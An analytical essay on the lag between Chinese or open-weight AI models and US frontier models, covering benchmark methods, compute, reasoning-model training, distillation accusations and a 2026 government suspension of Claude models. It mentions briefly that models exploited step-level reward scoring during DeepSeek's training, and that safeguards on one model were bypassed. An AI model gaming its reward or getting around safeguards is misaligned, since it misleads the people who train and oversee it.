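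The comparison suggests that know-how is a bigger obstacle than money, but two problems weaken this evidence. Much of China's support for its chipmakers comes from local governments and is hard to measure. Export controls have also kept China from buying the best machines, so its lag may partly reflect a lack of equipment rather than of know-how. Intel and Samsung are better tests because both could buy the equipment they wanted.

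Intel was the leading manufacturer of logic chips when it began work on its 10nm process, which was roughly as dense as TSMC's 7nm. It planned to start volume production around 2016 but didn't start until 2019, and TSMC overtook it in the meantime. Intel had tried to shrink its circuits by more than usual in one generation, using multiple patterning instead of EUV, and couldn't get the yields it needed. It was highly profitable throughout, so a shortage of money can't explain the delay.

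Intel's case shows that even a leader with decades of experience can lose about three years to a yield problem, but also that such a problem can be overcome. Intel now makes its Panther Lake processors on 18A, a much denser process. But selling a chip doesn't prove that it is cheap to make, and Intel's recovery has required very large investments as well as better engineering.

Samsung had trouble with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) even though it was the largest memory maker in the world. It struggled through 2024 to get its HBM3E chips approved for Nvidia's AI processors, while SK Hynix, which had nearly collapsed two decades earlier, became Nvidia's main HBM supplier. In the first quarter of 2025, SK Hynix earned more from DRAM than Samsung for the first time.

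Samsung had more money than SK Hynix and long experience making the DRAM chips that go into HBM. But HBM also requires stacking, connecting and cooling those chips, and the two companies bonded the layers differently. Samsung's general experience with memory evidently wasn't enough. Different priorities may also explain part of the gap, since SK Hynix committed to HBM before anyone knew how large the market would become.

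These cases show that money isn't sufficient for a follower, though it may still be necessary. They are also a selective sample, because rich firms' failures attract attention, while poorer firms usually drop out before anyone can measure their lag.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, had never made a chip, but it has substantial government funding, a 2nm process licensed from IBM and access to EUV machines. In July 2025 it announced that it had made working 2nm transistors, and it aims to begin volume production in 2027. Reaching volume production by then would be remarkably fast for a new company, and would suggest that a follower can buy much of the necessary know-how if the owner is willing to sell.

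The transistors are only weak evidence that Rapidus will succeed. Samsung took more than a year to go from its first working 1M chip to selling any, even though it already had experience with two earlier generations. IBM can teach Rapidus how to build a 2nm transistor, but it no longer mass-produces chips, so Rapidus will have to learn elsewhere how to make them at a good yield.

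## How far behind the leaders are follower AI models?

In 2026, the best Chinese AI models were probably about six months behind the best American ones. Published estimates for that year range from about one month to nine, mainly because they use different tests, cover different models and have different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI has separately measured the lags of Chinese models and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

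In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese developer. When the Chinese firm Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 estimated the model's lag on two indexes, the ECI and one from the ranking company Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published in September.

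| Follower | Period | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | 2023–25 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2 months | DeepSeek's own results |
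| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Chinese open-weight models | September 2026 | 4 months | Mozilla |

These gaps are all backward-looking. For cyber tasks such as breaking into computer networks, the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills resembled those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, a gap at the lower end of that range.

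### Deciding when a follower has caught up

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on April 24, 2026. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 149.2, slightly below GPT-5. Its lag depends on how much better an American model has to be before it counts as ahead.

| What counts as ahead | First American model ahead | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | GPT-5 (150.0), August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| More than one point higher | GPT-5 Pro (150.3), October 2025 | 6.5 months |
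| Higher by more than the likely error | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), November 2025 | 5.2 months |

These lags follow from Epoch's scores and release dates. In the last row, a model counts as ahead if its error range doesn't overlap with DeepSeek's, which is a rougher check than Epoch's. CAISI's eight-month figure is close to the first row because CAISI also found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5.

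Epoch used the one-point rule for Chinese models and a statistical rule for open-weight ones. For the statistical rule, it redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older record-holder if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the redraws. This rule favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the follower to have the higher score, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

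Average lags also differ from release-day lags, because a follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and then grows by a day every day until its next advance. Epoch averages the lag over every day in the period, while CAISI compared release dates. The maximum of 14 months in Epoch's Chinese series is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model first beat it in May 2024.

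### From points to months

In early 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points behind the best model of any kind. The leaders' score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which converts to 6 to 9.4 months. But Epoch's own estimate of the lag over the same period is four months.

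Most of the difference comes from the benefit of the doubt. Without it, Epoch's estimate is six months, which leaves only about one month to explain.

The rest probably comes from progress arriving in jumps, which Epoch's day-by-day method follows but dividing points by the average pace smooths out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026. The American record was 147.5 until GPT-5 raised it to 150 in August 2025, so the first American model to beat K2.5's score came out 5.7 months before K2.5 did. A straight line through the American records passes 148.2 in June 2025, which gives a lag of 7.3 months.

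Both figures can therefore be right. The four-month figure is the time since the leaders' best model was one that the tests couldn't clearly separate from the best open-weight model. The seven-month figure is the time the leaders need, at their average pace, to gain 8 points. The seven-month figure is a better estimate of a typical head start, because chance can make a follower look better or worse than it is, and the four-month method corrects only for the chance that it looks worse.

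Neither figure measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on how fast the follower improves. scaling01 projected that by March 2027 a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave dates in late December 2026. The article describes these as forward-looking gaps of about 9 to 11 months, but it counts from Mythos Preview's release in April. From July, when scaling01 made the projection, the remaining wait was five to eight months.

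These projections used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch's later score of 157.3 would probably have brought the dates forward.

### Tests that developers can't see in advance

DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI ran nine benchmarks, including two that were not public. V4 Pro came close to the American models on several well-known tests and fell well behind on others. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in five of the nine benchmarks.

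| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

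A developer can tune a model to a public test, either by training on similar tasks or by choosing the version that scores best. Such tuning would explain the weak results on the two private tests. Epoch AI also reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and thinks tuning is a plausible reason. But V4 Pro was weak on the public hacking challenges too. DeepSeek's report left out all three tests on which V4 Pro did worst, so DeepSeek may simply have reported the skills in which the model was strongest.

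Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 show a similar discrepancy. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. But CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Outsiders can't check the questions in private tests or repeat the work. CAISI also has an interest in the result. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI says its parent agency's aims include advancing American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article also notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant one.

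The criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't weaken the eight-month estimate much. CAISI chose its tests before it had the results and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that raised the maths scores by 5 to 10 percent. More importantly, Epoch's index, which doesn't rely on PortBench, also places DeepSeek V4 Pro just below GPT-5. The claim that the gap is widening has much less support.

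### Why a small gap in scores can be a long lag

Some estimates give the gap as a percentage of a score rather than in months. Stanford University's AI Index reports a gap of 2.7 percent on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. If the leader's rating is 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and the leader should win about 56 percent of votes against the follower.

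The percentage means very little because the starting point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the gap from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. Arena also measures which answers people prefer to their own questions, many of which don't need the most capable model. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena's front-end coding test and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on text.

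The gap is also small on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead there at 3 percent in October 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4.

Gaps like this tend to shrink as scores approach 100, even if the difference in ability stays the same. CAISI's statistical model shows why. It gives each AI model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

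1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's on any task. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek solves an easier task 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8 percent of the time. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and less than 3 on the second.

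A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. The three maths tests in CAISI's July assessment are saturated. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three leading American models all scored between 95 and 100 percent on each. On PortBench, the same five models ranged from 42 to 80 percent. Anyone who looked only at the maths results would conclude that there was no lag.

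The choice of tests also explains why Kimi K3 was just over a month behind on one index and more than four months behind on another. According to scaling01, short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 did well on both, but it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch's difficult FrontierMath problems.

By late November, Artificial Analysis had changed its method, and the gap on its index looked much bigger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a gap of 28 percent. Less than two months earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 3 percent. New American models account for some of the increase, but Chinese models also did worse on the added tests, including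 one that measures how often a model makes things up.

### Which followers, and behind whom?

"Chinese" and "open-weight" describe mostly the same models today, but they haven't always. In July 2024, the best open-weight model was an American one, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which matched a score that the leaders had passed only a month earlier. The best Chinese models had only recently caught up with GPT-4, which was already 16 months old. Epoch's long-run average lag is shorter for open-weight models than for Chinese ones partly for this reason and partly because its rule for open-weight models is more generous.

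Some Chinese models are closed, too. In May 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which has no downloadable version.

Testing a single developer's models can also exaggerate a country's lag. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier with an ECI score of 151. If any higher score counts as ahead, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at its release, compared with 8.5 months for V4 Pro.

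The leaders change as well. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models set a new record on the ECI, and the median record lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI set 12 of these records, Anthropic three and Google two, so a company often beat its own record. The lead passed from one company to another nine times. OpenAI lost it four times before June 2026 and regained it each time after 16 to 84 days.

These lags of a few weeks between leading companies are much shorter than the lag for Chinese models, but some new records beat the old ones by too little to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the likely error. A company can also regain the lead quickly because its next model was nearly finished when a rival's came out, just as a second drug can arrive soon after the first.

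By then, only two American companies were ahead of China. In Epoch's data from the start of September 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored higher than the Chinese model Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta scored 157.1, 156.2 and 155.2. The differences between these four models are too small to rank the companies with confidence, but some American companies were clearly behind the frontier too.

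### What the scores leave out

Public release dates don't show when a laboratory first had a capability. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, though scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been identical. The article estimates the model's ECI score at about 161. No public model reached that score until GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, so estimates based on public releases may date this level of capability two months too late.

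Unreleased models affect the two kinds of gap differently. Kimi K3 scored lower than Mythos Preview, but a public American model had already beaten K3's score by March 5, so using Mythos Preview's February date would lengthen K3's backward-looking gap by only nine days. The forward-looking gap could be much longer, because a leader with a better unreleased model is further ahead than outsiders can see.

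Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so the lag is longer than it looks only if American laboratories wait longer to release theirs. scaling01 thinks they do because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests this could add another month to the lag. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

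Tests that measure average success on short tasks can also easily miss differences in reliability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

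Kimi K3 had already caught up with the leaders in July if completing such an attack once is enough, but not if a model must complete it in most attempts. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even the best results don't show what a model could do against a well-protected company.

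Benchmark scores also leave out much of the cost of getting an answer. Kimi K3 generally needs more reasoning than American models to reach the same result, according to scaling01. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than an American model of similar ability, so a follower can trail in capability and still compete on price.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The table applies one rule throughout, because different organisations' methods vary too much for a comparison of their estimates to settle how far behind the followers are. It uses the ECI scores that Epoch published in September 2026 and counts an American model as ahead whenever its score is higher.

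| Date | Best Chinese model | American lead in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 2.4 months |
| June 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 5.1 | 5.5 months |
| September 1, 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5.2 | 4.5 months |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 months |
| March 1, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 months |
| June 1, 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.2 | 5.7 months |
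| September 1, 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 5.9 months |

From June 2025 on, the lag averages six months and has no clear trend. The first row is much lower because DeepSeek-R1 came out soon after OpenAI's o1, so the lag appears to grow during 2025. But Epoch AI, using an earlier set of scores, found no lag shorter than four months since 2023. Revisions to the data can therefore change a lag by more than a month.

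A single release can change the figure even more. By this rule, the Chinese lag was 7.1 months on July 15, 2026, and the release of Kimi K3 the next day reduced it to 4.4 months. People tend to write about the gap just after a release like this, when it is smallest.

Two reports from autumn 2026 disagree on whether Chinese developers' lag is shrinking or growing. Bloomberg Intelligence described the American lead in October as the smallest on record, but its evidence was a narrowing gap on one test where scores were already high. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could grow to nine months. This projection assumes that tighter rules on renting advanced chips abroad and better defences against distillation (training one AI model on another's outputs) will slow Chinese developers. The same article cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months,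 which is close to the average lag since mid-2025.

The lag has probably stayed at around six months since mid-2025. American models were almost certainly ahead overall throughout that period, since Epoch and CAISI both found this using different tests. A lag of less than two months or more than a year would be hard to reconcile with either set of results. But a real change of one or two months could easily go unnoticed, because the choice of rule, a revision of the index or the date of one release can each shift the estimate by that much.

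## What does a follower in AI need in order to catch up?

To match a leading AI model, a follower needs the know-how to build one, enough computing power, and the freedom to sell the result. It can save effort by training on the leading model's answers. Know-how has spread quickly since 2024, at least once someone had shown that a method worked. Chinese developers most clearly lack computing power.

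### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models because it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and earns rewards for good ones. It didn't publish the details of the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

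DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. It solved 79.8 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.2 percent for the December version of o1. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The company started with V3-Base, a general language model, and gave it problems with known answers. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each problem, and a program checked them. Each attempt then got a score relative to the others:

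*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r* is the attempt's own reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, leaving aside a reward for correct formatting. If four of the sixteen attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write attempts like the right ones. After 10,400 rounds and more than five million attempts, the model's accuracy on AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, without any examples of human reasoning.

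DeepSeek had to find out for itself how large a model this needs. Its early trials used general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and didn't improve. Models with 32 billion or more parameters did improve. The formula suggests one reason a weak model might struggle. If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them.

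DeepSeek also had to find out that checking the final answer was enough. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, an approach other researchers had published, but gave it up because steps were hard to define and check, and models learned to exploit the scoring. Finally, DeepSeek had to make the result usable, because the first version, R1-Zero, mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. It therefore trained R1 partly on edited versions of R1-Zero's reasoning.

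But DeepSeek had much of what it needed before o1-preview came out. Its researchers had published the scoring method earlier in 2024, and the training data for V3-Base had a July cutoff. The final reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took less than twelve days of computing in total. So the 4.3-month lag, like the gap between two drug approvals, is a poor guide to development time.

Companies that followed R1 had an easier task because DeepSeek released the model and explained the method. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said the company "basically showed its hand" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way (Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). Nathan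 Lambert, who researches open models, wrote that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models. Some had started work on their own models only after DeepSeek's success (Lambert, quoted in Willison 2025).

The blog sriramk compares the spread of reasoning models to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first one in 1954, and by the blog's count five more runners did so within two years. Knowing that something is possible lets a follower commit money to it with less risk. But the runners who followed Bannister had been training for years, and DeepSeek had also been preparing for years. The blog also attributes the quick spread to similar access to money and computing power, which fits the big American companies better than it fits DeepSeek.

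### What laboratories keep to themselves

R1 is unusually open. Epoch AI can estimate the training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) of most leading Chinese open-weight models, but it gives no figure for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2.

The leaders also guard the reasoning their models write before answering, which would be valuable training material. Anthropic has built tools to detect customers who try to extract it. Even DeepSeek didn't publish its training data. A follower can therefore learn the general method from papers but has to collect its own problems, build its own ways of checking answers, and find many settings by experiment.

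Publishing failures also saves followers money. Readers of DeepSeek's paper learn not to start with a small general model and not to expect much from rewarding each step. OpenAI's followers have no such account of failures, so they have to repeat some of the same mistakes.

### The $294,000 model

DeepSeek estimated that training R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

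| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The figure covers only reinforcement learning, the last stage of the project. V3-Base had already cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American, so the reinforcement learning added about 5 percent. The combined figure leaves out the failed trials with small models, a successful trial with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips, and the salaries of the people who ran them. It also applies only to a developer that can rent 512 suitable chips when it needs them.

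A leader has to pay for many more experiments than a follower. Epoch AI has estimated that the final training runs of released models used only a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A follower can skip some of the experiments that led nowhere, but not the final run, so imitation reduces the cost of research more than the cost of training.

### Chips and money

Chinese developers have far less to spend on computing than the largest American companies. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's planned yearly spending. These budgets cover serving customers as well as research, so they don't measure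 the gap in spending on training.

The gap also shows up in individual models. The table gives Epoch's estimates of compute, in trillion trillion calculations, and scores on its capability index. Epoch calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
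| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score five months later with perhaps an eleventh of its compute, and it far surpassed GPT-4 with about a quarter of GPT-4's. A follower can evidently reach a given level with much less compute than the leader used, partly because methods improve in the meantime. The estimates also leave out any compute another company spent on a model whose answers the follower trained on.

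Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each word or piece of a word. Moonshot and Alibaba store parameters with less precision, which makes their models cheaper to run. Chan attributes this focus largely to the shortage of chips. But the developers publish many of these techniques, so American companies, which have more hardware, can use them too.

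Efficiency may also help less with some abilities than with others. R1 matched o1 at mathematics but correctly answered only 30 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while o1 answered 47 percent. Larger models tend to remember more facts, so a lack of computing power is a plausible cause. The language of the training data is probably another, since R1 beat the older GPT-4o on a Chinese version of the test but lost to it on the English one.

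DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on H800 chips, which the United States stopped Nvidia from selling to China in 2023. Chinese companies have since turned to domestic suppliers, which had 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Chan expects these suppliers' individual chips to remain well behind Nvidia's, and SMIC's shortage of capacity limits how many they can supply.

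Chan concludes that the export controls slowed Chinese developers in the near term, though the lag alone can't confirm this. Chinese developers are around six months behind despite a large shortage of computing power. This might mean that chips matter little, or that these developers would have caught up if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted. Chan lists smuggled chips and data centres abroad among the ways they probably coped, so the shortage has been less severe than the rules alone would suggest.

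### Learning from the leader's answers

In the simplest version of distillation, a developer collects answers from a teacher model, discards the wrong ones, and trains a student model to reproduce the rest. Worked solutions let the student learn from problems it never solves itself, which would teach it nothing through trial and error. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers.

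AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. DeepSeek did this with R1, training several smaller models on 800,000 examples. It also trained a separate copy of one of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
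| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student did far better when it learned from a teacher than when it learned by trial and error, and it came within ten points of R1 on every test. The smallest student gained much less. It beat GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics competition but scored far below it in science and programming, so judging it by its AIME score alone would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

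*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, student models consistently picked up what a teacher had gained by training for a task, but only weakly or unreliably what it had gained by being larger. If this holds for the largest models, distillation is a poor substitute for the computing power that a bigger model requires.

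Students also tend to gain less than their teachers did. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) defines a transfer gap:

gap = (teacher's score after training − before) − (student's score after distillation − before)

If reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score by 20 points and distillation raised the student's by 12, the gap would be 8 points. A larger student can use more of the teacher's reasoning. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters successfully continued the teacher's partly written reasoning 71 percent of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 92 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation usually helped, but that on some tasks a distilled model did worse than before distillation.

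These students are far smaller than Kimi or DeepSeek's main models, so the percentages don't carry over to them. Researchers who own the teacher also see its full reasoning, while an outsider who pays for access to a closed model usually sees only a summary or the final answer. But a follower can keep training a model after distillation, and DeepSeek expected its students to improve substantially with reinforcement learning.

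### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research. OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models.

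| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got access through resellers. It matched some accounts to senior staff at Moonshot and to particular researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

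Outsiders can't check the account records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, and it used the same post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. But its claims are specific, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns, so large-scale distillation probably took place, though how much it helped is far less certain.

DeepSeek's most detailed public answer came earlier and concerns R1. It told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't deliberately included those answers. Mahmood (2026) nevertheless described R1 in testimony to Congress as the product of a distillation attack.

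The technical evidence mostly supports DeepSeek on this point. DeepSeek applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released a month before o1-preview and that therefore can't have been trained on o1's answers. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own finished version. Lewis Tunstall, another of the paper's referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's answers, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested it didn't need to. This evidence doesn't address the separate claim that DeepSeek used Claude later.

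A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States has used the distillation accusations to align its companies, Congress and government agencies against China. That may be partly true, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts existed.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and that a small team probably collected them. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the smaller versions of R1. This argument doesn't apply to MiniMax, whose 13 million exchanges were about sixteen times as many as those examples.

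The Chinese companies that collected the most answers from Claude don't have the best models, which suggests that those answers weren't the main source of Chinese progress. DeepSeek, which collected the fewest, had the best Chinese model on Epoch's index for much of 2025. Alibaba, which Anthropic didn't accuse in its post, has also held the top position. MiniMax collected the most but didn't lead on any of the dates in the previous section's comparison. The companies may have distilled other models too, so this is only a rough check.

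Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distillation, or training on the answers of leading models, gives a developer a useful start on reasoning but isn't the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan reaches a similar conclusion and points to original research by Chinese laboratories. Anthropic says these laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a company could save several months by distilling and still do most of the work itself. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves that is based on more than judgment.

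Cutting off access to American models would also hinder followers less than it once would have, because they can train on open-weight models without an account with any provider. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes open-weight models as strong enough to serve as teachers, and they may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them.

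### Legal and voluntary limits

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer doesn't need approval under American law before it sells its product, but the government can still stop a release. On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

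The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The Fable line continued after the suspension and had reached version 5.2 by late November.

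The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already chosen to limit Mythos 5, the stronger cyber model, to selected organisations it calls Glasswing partners, while offering Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking.

Limits like these affect the lag because they delay the leader's customers without taking away what the leader has learned, and because they deprive distillers of a model whose outputs they can train on. MiniMax could switch to a new Claude model within a day only because Anthropic was selling it. But the June 12 order could have slowed Anthropic's research too, because it barred foreign employees from using the company's best models.

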